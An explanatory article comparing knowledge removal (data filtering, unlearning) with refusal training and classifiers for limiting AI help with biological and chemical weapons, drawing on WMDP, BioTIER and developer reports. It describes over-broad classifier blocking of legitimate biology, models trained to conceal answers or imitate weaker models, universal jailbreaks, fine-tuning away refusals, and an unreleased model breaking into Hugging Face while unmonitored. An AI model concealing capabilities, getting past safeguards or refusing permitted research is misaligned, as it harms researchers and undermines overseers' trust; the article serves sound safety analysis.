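# Removing dangerous biology and chemistry knowledge from AI models, compared with refusing to share it

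## How a model acquires dangerous knowledge and how that knowledge is measured

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, limit the help these models can give with biological and chemical weapons in two ways. They can stop a model from answering, either by training it to decline certain requests or by running a separate program that screens its inputs and outputs. They can also restrict the model's capability, meaning what it knows or can do at all, by keeping dangerous text out of its training data or by altering the model after training to remove that knowledge. Much of this biology and chemistry is dual use, meaning it is useful for vaccine research as well as weapons work, so either kind of limit can hinder legitimate scientists.

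According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

### From training text to weights

A language model is a file of numbers called weights, each of which sets the strength of a connection between two of the simple processing units in a neural network. An algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights during training. The model makes a prediction about a piece of text, and the algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights so that the next prediction is slightly better. After enough repetitions, the weights store grammar, geography, organic chemistry and much else, but not as separate entries that someone could find and delete. The weights that store a fact about a virus also store other things. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*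 (2026) identifies several standard removal methods that act on weights the model also uses for its general abilities.

Developers first collect and clean the training text. In pretraining, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, and some of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Finally, the developers build a system around the model, with a chat window, web access and often a filter for harmful content.

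Models acquire dangerous knowledge mostly during pretraining, as a by-product of learning from the web and the scientific literature. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage and that developers struggle to remove it later. Post-training seems to change how a model responds more than what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over the model's underlying abilities. If that is right, a model trained to decline a question about a pathogen may know the answer as well as it did before that training.

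Here, a model "knows" information if its weights hold it in a form the model can use, even if it never appears in an answer. The main safeguards act at different stages, and they differ in whether they limit what the model knows or what it says.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data filtering | Before the model reads the text | Takes chosen material out of the training data |
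| Knowledge localisation | During pretraining | Collects chosen knowledge in a marked part of the weights, which the developer can later delete |
| Unlearning | After pretraining | Changes the weights so that the model loses chosen knowledge |
| Refusal training | After pretraining | Trains the model to decline certain requests |
| Safety classifier | At the time of use | Screens requests and answers, and can block them |

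Safeguards applied at the same stage can affect knowledge differently. Unlearning and refusal training both change a model's weights after pretraining, but only unlearning is meant to remove knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) sorts safeguards into those that constrain access to a capability, those that remove it after pretraining and those that prevent it from forming. It lists refusal training with unlearning, among the interventions after pretraining. That grouping makes sense for an engineer deciding when to intervene, but it doesn't separate limiting a model's output from removing its knowledge.

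### Who holds the weights

A developer that serves a model keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can run classifiers on every exchange, check who its customers are, and withdraw a model if problems emerge. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version.

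OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Casper and colleagues put its downloads at over three million a month, and OpenAI cannot recall those copies. Users can switch off any accompanying classifier or fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot see how they use it. This is why so much of the research on removing knowledge concerns open-weight models: disabling a model's refusals exposes less if the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues also cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best models available only through developers' servers by only six to twelve months, so a capability now protected by classifiers may be available in a downloadable model within about a year.

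### What should go and what should stay

Any attempt at removal must define a forget domain, which is the knowledge to remove, and a retain domain, which is the knowledge to keep. Maiwald and colleagues, who work on models of proteins, take all viral proteins as their forget domain and everything else as their retain domain. They judge a method by how much it lowers performance on the forget domain without lowering it on the retain domain.

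Real training text is harder to divide. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) treats the two domains as ideals that a developer may never observe directly. The developer has only a classifier's estimate for each document, so the paper sorts text into three groups: text that clearly belongs to the forget domain, text that clearly does not, and text that the classifier can't place confidently. A virology review that helps vaccine designers but also touches on dangerous methods could plausibly end up in any of the three.

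The word "unlearning" also has more than one meaning. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) defines it strictly, as removing the effects of chosen training data or knowledge from an existing model without training a replacement from scratch. Others use it more loosely. O'Brien and colleagues put the word in quotation marks and use it for suppressing capabilities generally. Shilov and colleagues call one technique for editing finished models "traditional" unlearning, which suggests that their own method, applied during pretraining, is a newer kind. Writers sometimes also apply the term to models that never learned the material. These models have nothing to unlearn, and they may behave quite differently from models that had the knowledge removed when someone tries to teach them the subject.

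### The WMDP test

To find out whether removal has worked, researchers need a test of hazardous knowledge that is safe to publish. They usually use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) on behalf of a consortium that included the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and more than a dozen universities. It cost over $200,000 to develop. The test has 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,987 are on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

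The questions are a "proxy" for the most dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues divide knowledge into three bands: general science, which everyone wants models to keep; information too dangerous to print; and, between them, facts that lead up to the dangerous material, are closely related to it or form a component of it. The questions come from this middle band. The design assumes that a model without that knowledge will also lack most of the information too dangerous to print.

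The team also screened the questions to avoid publishing sensitive information. Experts flagged questions that seemed sensitive, and the team dropped them immediately. Two more specialists checked every biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers then helped assess the whole set against US export-control rules. The team withheld 122 biology questions through this screening and later used them as a private test. A model with seven billion weights scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as a stand-in for the sensitive ones, although the evidence comes from one fairly small model and one unlearning method.

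WMDP tests only knowledge. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knowledge tests from tests of applied research skill, tests of refusal, and trials that measure whether people do better laboratory work with a model's help. Its own set of 542 prompts tests refusal, so a model could decline every dangerous prompt in it while knowing all the answers. Refusals have little effect on WMDP scores because the scoring software checks which of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates as most probable, instead of asking for a written reply.

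Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but they don't take a high score as proof of danger, because making a weapon requires far more than correct answers.

### Reading a score

Random guessing gets one question in four right on average, so 25% is the bottom of the scale. With 1,273 biology questions, a guesser's score varies little, falling between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 95 attempts out of 100.

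The floor also means that raw scores overstate knowledge. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest. Its expected score is then

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

Li and colleagues applied an unlearning method called RMU to Yi-34B, an open-weight chat model, targeting biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry. They tested whether the model retained the knowledge it was meant to keep using MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects in the same four-option format.

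| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 75.3 | 30.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| MMLU college biology | 88.9 | 84.0 |
| MMLU virology | 57.2 | 22.3 |

According to the formula, the share of WMDP biology answers that the model knew fell from about 67% to about 8%, while on MMLU, the general examination, it fell only from 63% to 61%. Every removal method is meant to produce this pattern, with the hazardous score close to the floor and general knowledge nearly unchanged. However, the last row shows that ordinary virology, which Li and colleagues wanted to keep, dropped to the level of guessing. This barely affected the MMLU average because virology is only one of 57 subjects. A single retain score can therefore hide serious damage to subjects close to the forget domain, where legitimate researchers are most likely to notice it.

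A model can also score above the 25% floor without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP biology. They made two stricter versions of the test. One discards the questions that three other models could guess from the options alone, leaving 868. The other has 1,076 questions and makes the model rate each answer separately, so that it cannot compare options. The longest-answer rule would beat the unlearned Yi-34B by 15 points on the original test. This suggests that unlearning did more than erase facts, because a model that lacked the knowledge but still read the questions normally might have exploited some of those cues.

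### Hidden or lost

Even on a perfect test, a model that scores near 25% may have lost the knowledge, or the knowledge may still be in its weights while something prevents the model from reaching the answer. The outputs look identical either way, so researchers have tried to examine the model's internals.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and watches for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto measures the model's internal activity instead of a suspect's pulse. He or she records the activity at each answer option, subtracts the average for the wrong options from the value for the right one, and averages these differences over many questions the model can answer. This gives a direction in the model's internal space for "recognised as correct". For a new question,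 the option whose activity points furthest along that direction is the one the model recognises.

When eight models were told to answer falsely, this method found the concealed answer 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models did not know, it picked the right option only 28% to 40% of the time. It also worked on most models that had learned to withhold answers through other forms of training, though less well (63%) on one that had learned to imitate a weaker model. After unlearning, by RMU and by a second method, its accuracy fell to the level seen on questions the model had never known. Similarly, simple detectors that Li and colleagues had trained on the internal activity of their unlearned models did barely better than chance.

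Unlearning therefore appears to do more than stop a model from expressing what it knows, but how much more is disputed. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that existing methods produce an illusion of forgetting. It separates the decoder, which turns internal activity into words, from the backbone, which produces that activity. Training can make the decoder ignore information that the backbone still encodes, and changing the decoder alone cannot reduce the encoded amount to zero. The two positions are compatible if methods differ in where they act, and *SoK* (2025), a survey, does distinguish methods meant to remove knowledge from those meant only to suppress it. RMU disrupts the internal activity itself, so a detector that reads this activity finds little of the information.

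However, knowledge may remain in a model even when a detector finds none. Dingeto acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some "erased" knowledge, and that a model can be trained to evade the detector. Li and colleagues concede that RMU, which changes only three layers of the network, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

"Hidden" knowledge thus ranges from answers that the right prompt would elicit to answers that no prompt can elicit but a little training would restore. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels of unlearning. At the lowest, the model merely stops producing the answers under ordinary prompts. At the middle level, its internal representation of the knowledge is weaker but still present. At the highest, the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten, which remains an unsolved problem for large language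 models.

A relearning test is more demanding than any multiple-choice test. Researchers fine-tune the model after the removal and measure how much of the knowledge returns and how quickly. A model that has lost the knowledge should need about as much training to learn it as a model that never had it. If the knowledge returns much faster than that, it was probably still in the model.

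## How refusals and classifiers block biology and chemistry requests

Refusal training and safety classifiers leave dangerous knowledge in the weights, so a model can do very well on a knowledge test and still refuse nearly every dangerous request. In Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), Muse Spark Contemplating, which Meta offers through its Meta AI chat assistant, correctly answered 90.3% of the WMDP biology questions it didn't refuse. By the guessing formula given earlier, it knew about 87% of the answers. With its safeguards running, it refused 95.4% of the risky prompts in BioTIER and 99.8% of a set of requests about chemical agents. Meta rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and "moderate or lower" with them.

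Developers usually combine refusal training and classifiers with other safeguards. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, also covers monitoring and control over who gets access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists alignment training, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Sandboxing contains the models during research, while the other three affect what happens when a user asks for something dangerous.

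### Training a model to refuse

After pretraining, developers collect requests they want the model to decline, along with similar-looking harmless ones, and fine-tune the model on suitable replies to both. They often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which a person or another program grades the model's replies. The harmless requests are necessary because if graders rewarded only refusals, the model would learn to decline any question that mentioned a virus.

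Even a well-trained model complies with some harmful requests and refuses some harmless ones. The AI company Reflection used reinforcement learning in the safety training of Beam, its first open-weight model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refuses or pivots away from 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over all the categories of harm tested, and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

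Newer models do not always refuse more reliably than older ones. Mythos 5.1 belongs to Anthropic's most capable line, but in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, Anthropic found that it cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. It was also more willing to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify; "I work in a vaccine laboratory" would be one such claim.

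### Classifiers outside the model

A safety classifier gives the developer a second check that does not depend on the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a restricted biology task or the model produces harmful output.

Anthropic calls its technique Constitutional Classifiers because each classifier starts from a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content to restrict or allow. Staff write the rules, create examples that follow them, and use those to train the classifier. They then check that it blocks restricted content and allows the rest. The classifier must also work quickly and resist attempts to bypass it. If it blocks too much or too little, Anthropic can rewrite the rules and retrain the classifier without retraining Fable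 5.

It is hard to decide which requests to block. Anthropic divides biology content into clearly harmful, dual-use, very probably benign and clearly benign. It blocks the first two groups, and some of the third as a safety margin, because a classifier set exactly at the edge of dual-use research would let some of that research through. These restrictions cover much legitimate work. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed captopril, a high blood pressure drug, after isolating toxic components of snake venom.

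When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifier's safety margin so wide that it blocked almost all biology requests. The company expected this to frustrate biologists, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. Over the following weeks, staff rewrote the constitution to describe permitted benign uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In August, Anthropic reported that the new version intervened in about 85% fewer biology-related requests across its products. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology should now mostly get through.

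The 85% figure shows how quickly a developer can adjust a classifier, but not how accurate the adjusted classifier is. Anthropic reported that it still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use research content, but gave no rate and no estimate of how many of the remaining interventions were mistakes.

### Transfer to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifier flags a request, the system sends it to Opus 5, a capable model that knows less about biology. Anthropic calls this a fallback. According to its assessments, Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help that they could not find elsewhere. Opus 5 could not help such a user as much.

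When a classifier wrongly flags a harmless question, a fallback means the user still gets an answer, though from a less capable model. The difference matters more to a virologist than to a student, because the virologist may need the stronger model for the very subjects that trigger the fallback. After the August update, Fable 5 still passed requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for professional research or drug development.

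Anthropic protects some of its models more strictly than others. It introduced its "AI Safety Level 3" measures against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4. In later refusal tests by Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic's top models refused over 90% of risky biology prompts, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%. This difference makes sense if smaller models are less capable of giving dangerous help.

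### Wider access for vetted users

Because the classifier is separate from the model, a developer can apply different rules to different customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to approved organisations.

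At first, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. By November 2026, organisations doing beneficial biomedical research could apply for access through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which also offers more permissive safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models. In May 2026, OpenAI announced its own programme, Rosalind Biodefense, to help trusted developers prepare for pandemics and biological threats.

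The weak point of such programmes is verification. Marshall and colleagues warn that approved users may share their credentials, that outsiders may impersonate them, and that institutions differ in how well they supervise their staff. A developer can confirm that someone works at a university far more easily than it can confirm their intentions.

### What BioTIER measures

A useful test of a refusal system has to count both the harmful requests it answers and the harmless requests it refuses. SecureBio, which also contributed to WMDP, designed BioTIER to do this. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review and be approved unanimously. The prompts range from single sentences to long research scenarios, so that a model can't do well just by reacting to alarming words. They fall into three tiers.

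| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the highest-risk topics | No one, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Legitimate research with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including questions close to the line | Everyone |

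For an ordinary user, a model should refuse the 398 prompts in the first two tiers and answer the 144 in the third. Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt to each model ten times. They counted a reply as a refusal if the developer's system blocked it. Otherwise, three small AI models voted on whether the reply contained the substance of what the prompt asked for. An answer with warnings counted as an answer, and a vague reply on a related subject counted as a refusal.

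Across 52 models from ten developers, the share of risky prompts refused ranged from 5.6% for an open-weight model to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's full-size GPT-5 refused 73.4%, and the best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1%.

Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, but many of them refused few prompts of any kind. The strictest models answered fewer benign prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest refusal score, answered the fewest, at 76.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. These figures probably overstate how often the two models refuse everyday biology questions, since ten of the 24 themes in the benign tier are deliberately borderline, and most of the two models' unnecessary refusals were on those themes. But people who work on infectious disease routinely ask borderline questions. Anthropic's models tended to refuse conceptual questions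 as well as practical ones, which would affect teachers and students more than laboratory staff.

Nearly all the models in the test also shared a weakness in one of the highest-risk themes, which SecureBio has not named, and most answered every prompt in it. That theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the risky prompts that the four strictest models answered. Only ten of the 398 risky prompts were usually refused by every model, and the most permissive model answered 379 of them at least some of the time. One company's strict policy therefore does limited good while a comparably capable model with a lax policy is available.

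A BioTIER score measures whether a model answers or refuses. The test doesn't check whether the answers are correct or useful, so the score gives only an upper limit on how much dangerous information the model provides during the test. BioTIER also uses single messages and doesn't try to get around the safeguards, so a model could refuse nearly all of its requests and still comply with a persistent user.

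### Scores that change after release

Refusal scores also go out of date. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four leading models in July 2026, three models' scores on the risky prompts had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points. SecureBio then began testing models regularly and found further changes in the autumn (*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026).

| Model | Period (2026) | Risky prompts refused (%) | Benign prompts answered (%) |
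|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5 → 73.5 | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2 → 52.3 | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2 → 68.0 | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9 → 95.0 | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| Grok 4.7 | October to November | 88.5 → about 80 | Stayed at about 97–99 |
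| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | Stayed at about 99 | 37.3 → 56.7 |

In May, all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals came from the model's own replies, but by July nearly all were blocks by the system around it. SecureBio infers that Google had added a new layer or tightened an existing one rather than changed the model's own behaviour. The model's score on benign prompts hardly changed, so protection can improve without causing more unnecessary refusals. Meta's June report gives a third figure for the same model, 61.5%, which is another reason not to treat any single score as fixed.

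Claude Opus 5.5 changed in the opposite direction. Within a week, the number of benign prompts it answered rose from about 54 of the 144 to about 82, while it still refused almost all the risky ones. SecureBio again traced the change to blocks outside the model, and Anthropic says it has been reducing false alarms from its classifiers.

Even after that improvement, Opus 5.5 answered far fewer benign prompts than Opus 4.8, which had answered at least 86%. It also refused about four percentage points more of the risky prompts. On BioTIER, Opus 5.5 therefore refused about 16 more risky prompts than Opus 4.8 and more than 40 additional benign ones. Whether the extra refusals are justified depends on how much more dangerous help the newer model could give, which BioTIER does not measure.

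The declines for GPT-5.5 and the two Grok models show the risk of safeguards that are so easy to adjust. A developer can loosen them as quickly as tighten them, and the system card published at launch will still report the old results.

### What monitoring can catch

A single request rarely reveals much about the person who sent it. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes OpenAI's assessment of ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks. OpenAI concluded that someone trying to build a biological weapon would probably have to keep asking questions for weeks or months, giving the company time to notice and step in. Meta also has systems that assess users' activity over long periods, but it keeps the details private so as not to weaken them. OpenAI monitors most internal and external uses of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI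 tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

*Detecting and Countering Misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), a 154-page report from September 2026, is the most detailed published account of what such monitoring finds. It describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and five of its case studies concern biology. McPhillips (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, that the users were working scientists. They had bypassed Claude's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. In one 30-day period, Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts that might be cause for concern.

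In one case, a scientist asked Claude for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, to study how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Such research can be legitimate and can lead to vaccines, so the subject alone did not show whether the request was dangerous. Anthropic was worried partly because of the institution linked to the grant, The National (2026) reported.

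Removing virology knowledge from Claude would have made it less useful for the application, but would not have exposed that connection or anything else about the applicant. By monitoring its service, Anthropic could link related accounts, ban them, share its findings with the authorities and improve its safeguards.

These cases are weaker evidence that monitoring stops weapons programmes. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know whether the scientists meant any harm, so some of the banned users may have been doing ordinary science. The company withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because of this uncertainty, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, so outsiders can't check its judgement. Nearly all the misuse in the report involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so the report also provides little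 evidence of how well the stricter safeguards on Fable work.

### Protection that depends on the developer

Refusals and classifiers leave the model's abilities intact. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, which included an exercise on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people working without it would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions. The help had clear limits, since no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Fable 5.2 has the same weights as Mythos 5.2, so only its safeguards keep the general public from getting the same help.

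Determined users have sometimes bypassed these layers. When that happens on a company's own servers, the company can find the accounts, close them and retrain the classifier. It can't do this for a copy of the weights on someone else's computer, where fine-tuning can also undo the refusal training. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment of Muse Spark Contemplating because users cannot access the underlying model, so its "moderate or lower" rating applies only while they lack that access.

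## Why developers separate limits on capability from refusals

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model's weights, so people can still reach it. They can find a request that the model answers despite its training or, if they can retrain the model, fine-tune it until it stops refusing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) acknowledges that people can easily find "universal jailbreaks" online, which are techniques that get past a model's refusals across a whole subject. These work on most current models that don't have strong classifiers around them.

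A capability restriction aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. If a model never learned a fact, or has really lost it, no prompt will elicit it, and removing the model's refusals won't expose it. An attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge, which a person without expertise may be unable to do.

This argument holds only if developers actually remove the knowledge. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it, and conclude that refusal training mostly suppresses it. Data filtering and some kinds of unlearning are meant to remove the capability, but unlearning that merely hides the knowledge has the same flaw as a refusal. Filtering requires the developer to find nearly every document that teaches the capability, and even then a model may work out harmful information from harmless text.

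### Where each kind of limit helps

Refusals and classifiers work best when the developer serves the model from its own computers. Anthropic pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak they find in its classifiers, and an average of more than 100 people a month have taken part. Between May 2025 and February 2026, the company learned of no public universal jailbreak that worked against them. Researchers found some privately, and Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped. Even so, it expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works only briefly would have limited use.

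But classifiers protect only the traffic they screen. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported an 11-month gap in screening, after which Anthropic downgraded its February verdict on the risk. The 133 million figure counts all exchanges, not just dangerous ones. OpenAI had a comparable lapse in cybersecurity. Its monitoring was not running on an unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A model that lacks dangerous knowledge is still safe when the classifier is off, so removal has some value even on a developer's own servers.

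Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads training examples and the developer runs the training. Anthropic filters these examples for harmful content, then runs automated tests to check that the model's safety training still works. The classifiers matter more here than the model's own refusals because they are separate programs that the customer's data can't weaken. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model would limit the damage if harmful examples got through the filter, unless those examples restored the knowledge.

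Someone who steals the weights gets the model without its classifiers, account checks or monitoring. Anthropic considers both a thief who uses the model privately and one who makes an unprotected copy widely available. It believes most attackers would find its weights difficult to steal, but it doesn't extend that claim to sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers. Refusals would offer little protection against those groups, because they could fine-tune the model to stop refusing. Removed knowledge would still be missing from the stolen copy, but a state may have the money and experts to put it back. Removal would probably help more if the stolen model spread to people with fewer resources.

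An open-weight release gives everyone the access a thief would get by stealing a model's weights. Refusals still deter people who use the model unmodified, and a company that hosts a copy can add its own classifiers. Neither safeguard stops someone who retrains a private copy, so the case for removing dangerous knowledge is strongest for open-weight models. But removal is also hardest to sustain in these models, because anyone can try to reverse it for as long as they like.

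### Thresholds for what a model could do

The large developers publish safety frameworks that tie safeguards to capability thresholds, which describe what a model could help someone do. Developers check models against these thresholds by testing what they can do when they don't refuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best available tools. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests may include fine-tuning. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the similar aim of not underestimating a model's full capabilities among the features that such frameworks share.

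A test of the finished product would not separate the model's ability from the strength of its safeguards. A developer needs to know the ability first to decide how strong the safeguards must be.

Anthropic tested how much Claude models with their safeguards removed could help people plan a biological weapon. Participants had two days to draft a plan, using either the internet alone or the internet and a Claude model, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results. The internet-only group scored 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times the internet-only score. Every plan written with Opus 4 still contained critical failures.

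Anthropic had set its threshold for stricter protections at 2.8 times the internet group's score, or 70%. Opus 4 scored below this, but with a margin of 13 points either way, so the trial couldn't show whether it had reached the threshold. Anthropic applied the stricter protections because it could no longer rule out the need for them. A written plan is also far from being a weapon, and Anthropic notes that experts disagree about how much practical laboratory skill matters.

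The developers' thresholds for biology and chemistry are similar, but they trigger different responses.

| Developer | The model could… | What the threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage | At least "AI Safety Level 3" protections: classifiers, access controls and security for the weights |
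| Anthropic, novel weapons (February 2026) | Help moderately resourced groups, such as teams with expert backing, to develop new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | At least the same protections |
| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Strong safeguards against misuse before release, and strong security controls |
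| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without human intervention | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | A reviewed case that the safeguards are adequate before release, and security for the weights |

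The frameworks change often. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons in May to track the danger more closely, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, repeats the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word as its second and third "tiers". In August, OpenAI announced it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

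OpenAI's Critical threshold has the most drastic consequence, since it stops development as well as release. But its framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to judge that relaxing them did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic committed to Level 3 protections regardless of what competitors do, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

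Anthropic and OpenAI measure capability separately from refusals when they assess risk, but neither company's threshold requires it to remove any knowledge. OpenAI's framework states that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". For misuse, it suggests showing that the model robustly refuses, that monitoring catches malicious users in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.

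Under these rules, removal has one advantage over refusals, which cannot lower the result of a test that switches them off. A model that has really lost its dangerous knowledge might fall below the threshold. For an open-weight release, OpenAI would have to test the model after fine-tuning, so any knowledge that fine-tuning quickly restored would still affect the result.

### A goal separate from alignment

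In a February 2026 position paper, Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should explicitly treat "capability control" as a separate goal from alignment, which means getting a model to follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context, because the same explanation may be appropriate in a classroom and unethical or illegal elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Siddiqui and colleagues define capability control as setting limits that apply in every context, such as never giving anyone detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal.

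Siddiqui and colleagues use "capability control" to cover filtering training data, changing a model's weights, and filtering the finished system's inputs, outputs and actions. Under their definition, a classifier that always blocks a topic counts even though the model still has the knowledge. They distinguish fixed prohibitions from case-by-case judgement, rather than what a model knows from what it will say.

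They recommend combining training-data filtering, changes to the model's weights, and filters on the finished system because each fails in a different way. Data filtering misses documents, and correcting a mistake may require retraining the model. Changes to the weights can leave some of the knowledge in place, and attackers can get around the finished system's filters. A developer that treats capability control as a by-product of alignment may concentrate on training and neglect the other layers.

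Separate goals would also need separate tests. A developer can judge alignment by whether the model responds sensibly to different people and purposes, but a prohibition has to hold up against someone trying to break it. The paper also conjectures that capability control causes most of the performance loss that people blame on alignment, citing models that refuse harmless requests. This evidence is weak because those models may be poor at judging context, which is an alignment problem.

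Absolute limits also suit only a small part of biology, such as the topics in BioTIER's strictest tier. Extending them to the dual-use research in its second tier would deny answers to verified scientists who need them.

### The case against removal

Knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and defences against an outbreak. OpenAI argued in June 2026 that advanced AI can help expert teams identify biological threats earlier and develop countermeasures. It had introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology, drug discovery and medicine, two months earlier. Removing virology from every model would sacrifice these uses and might do little to hinder states or groups that have their own experts.

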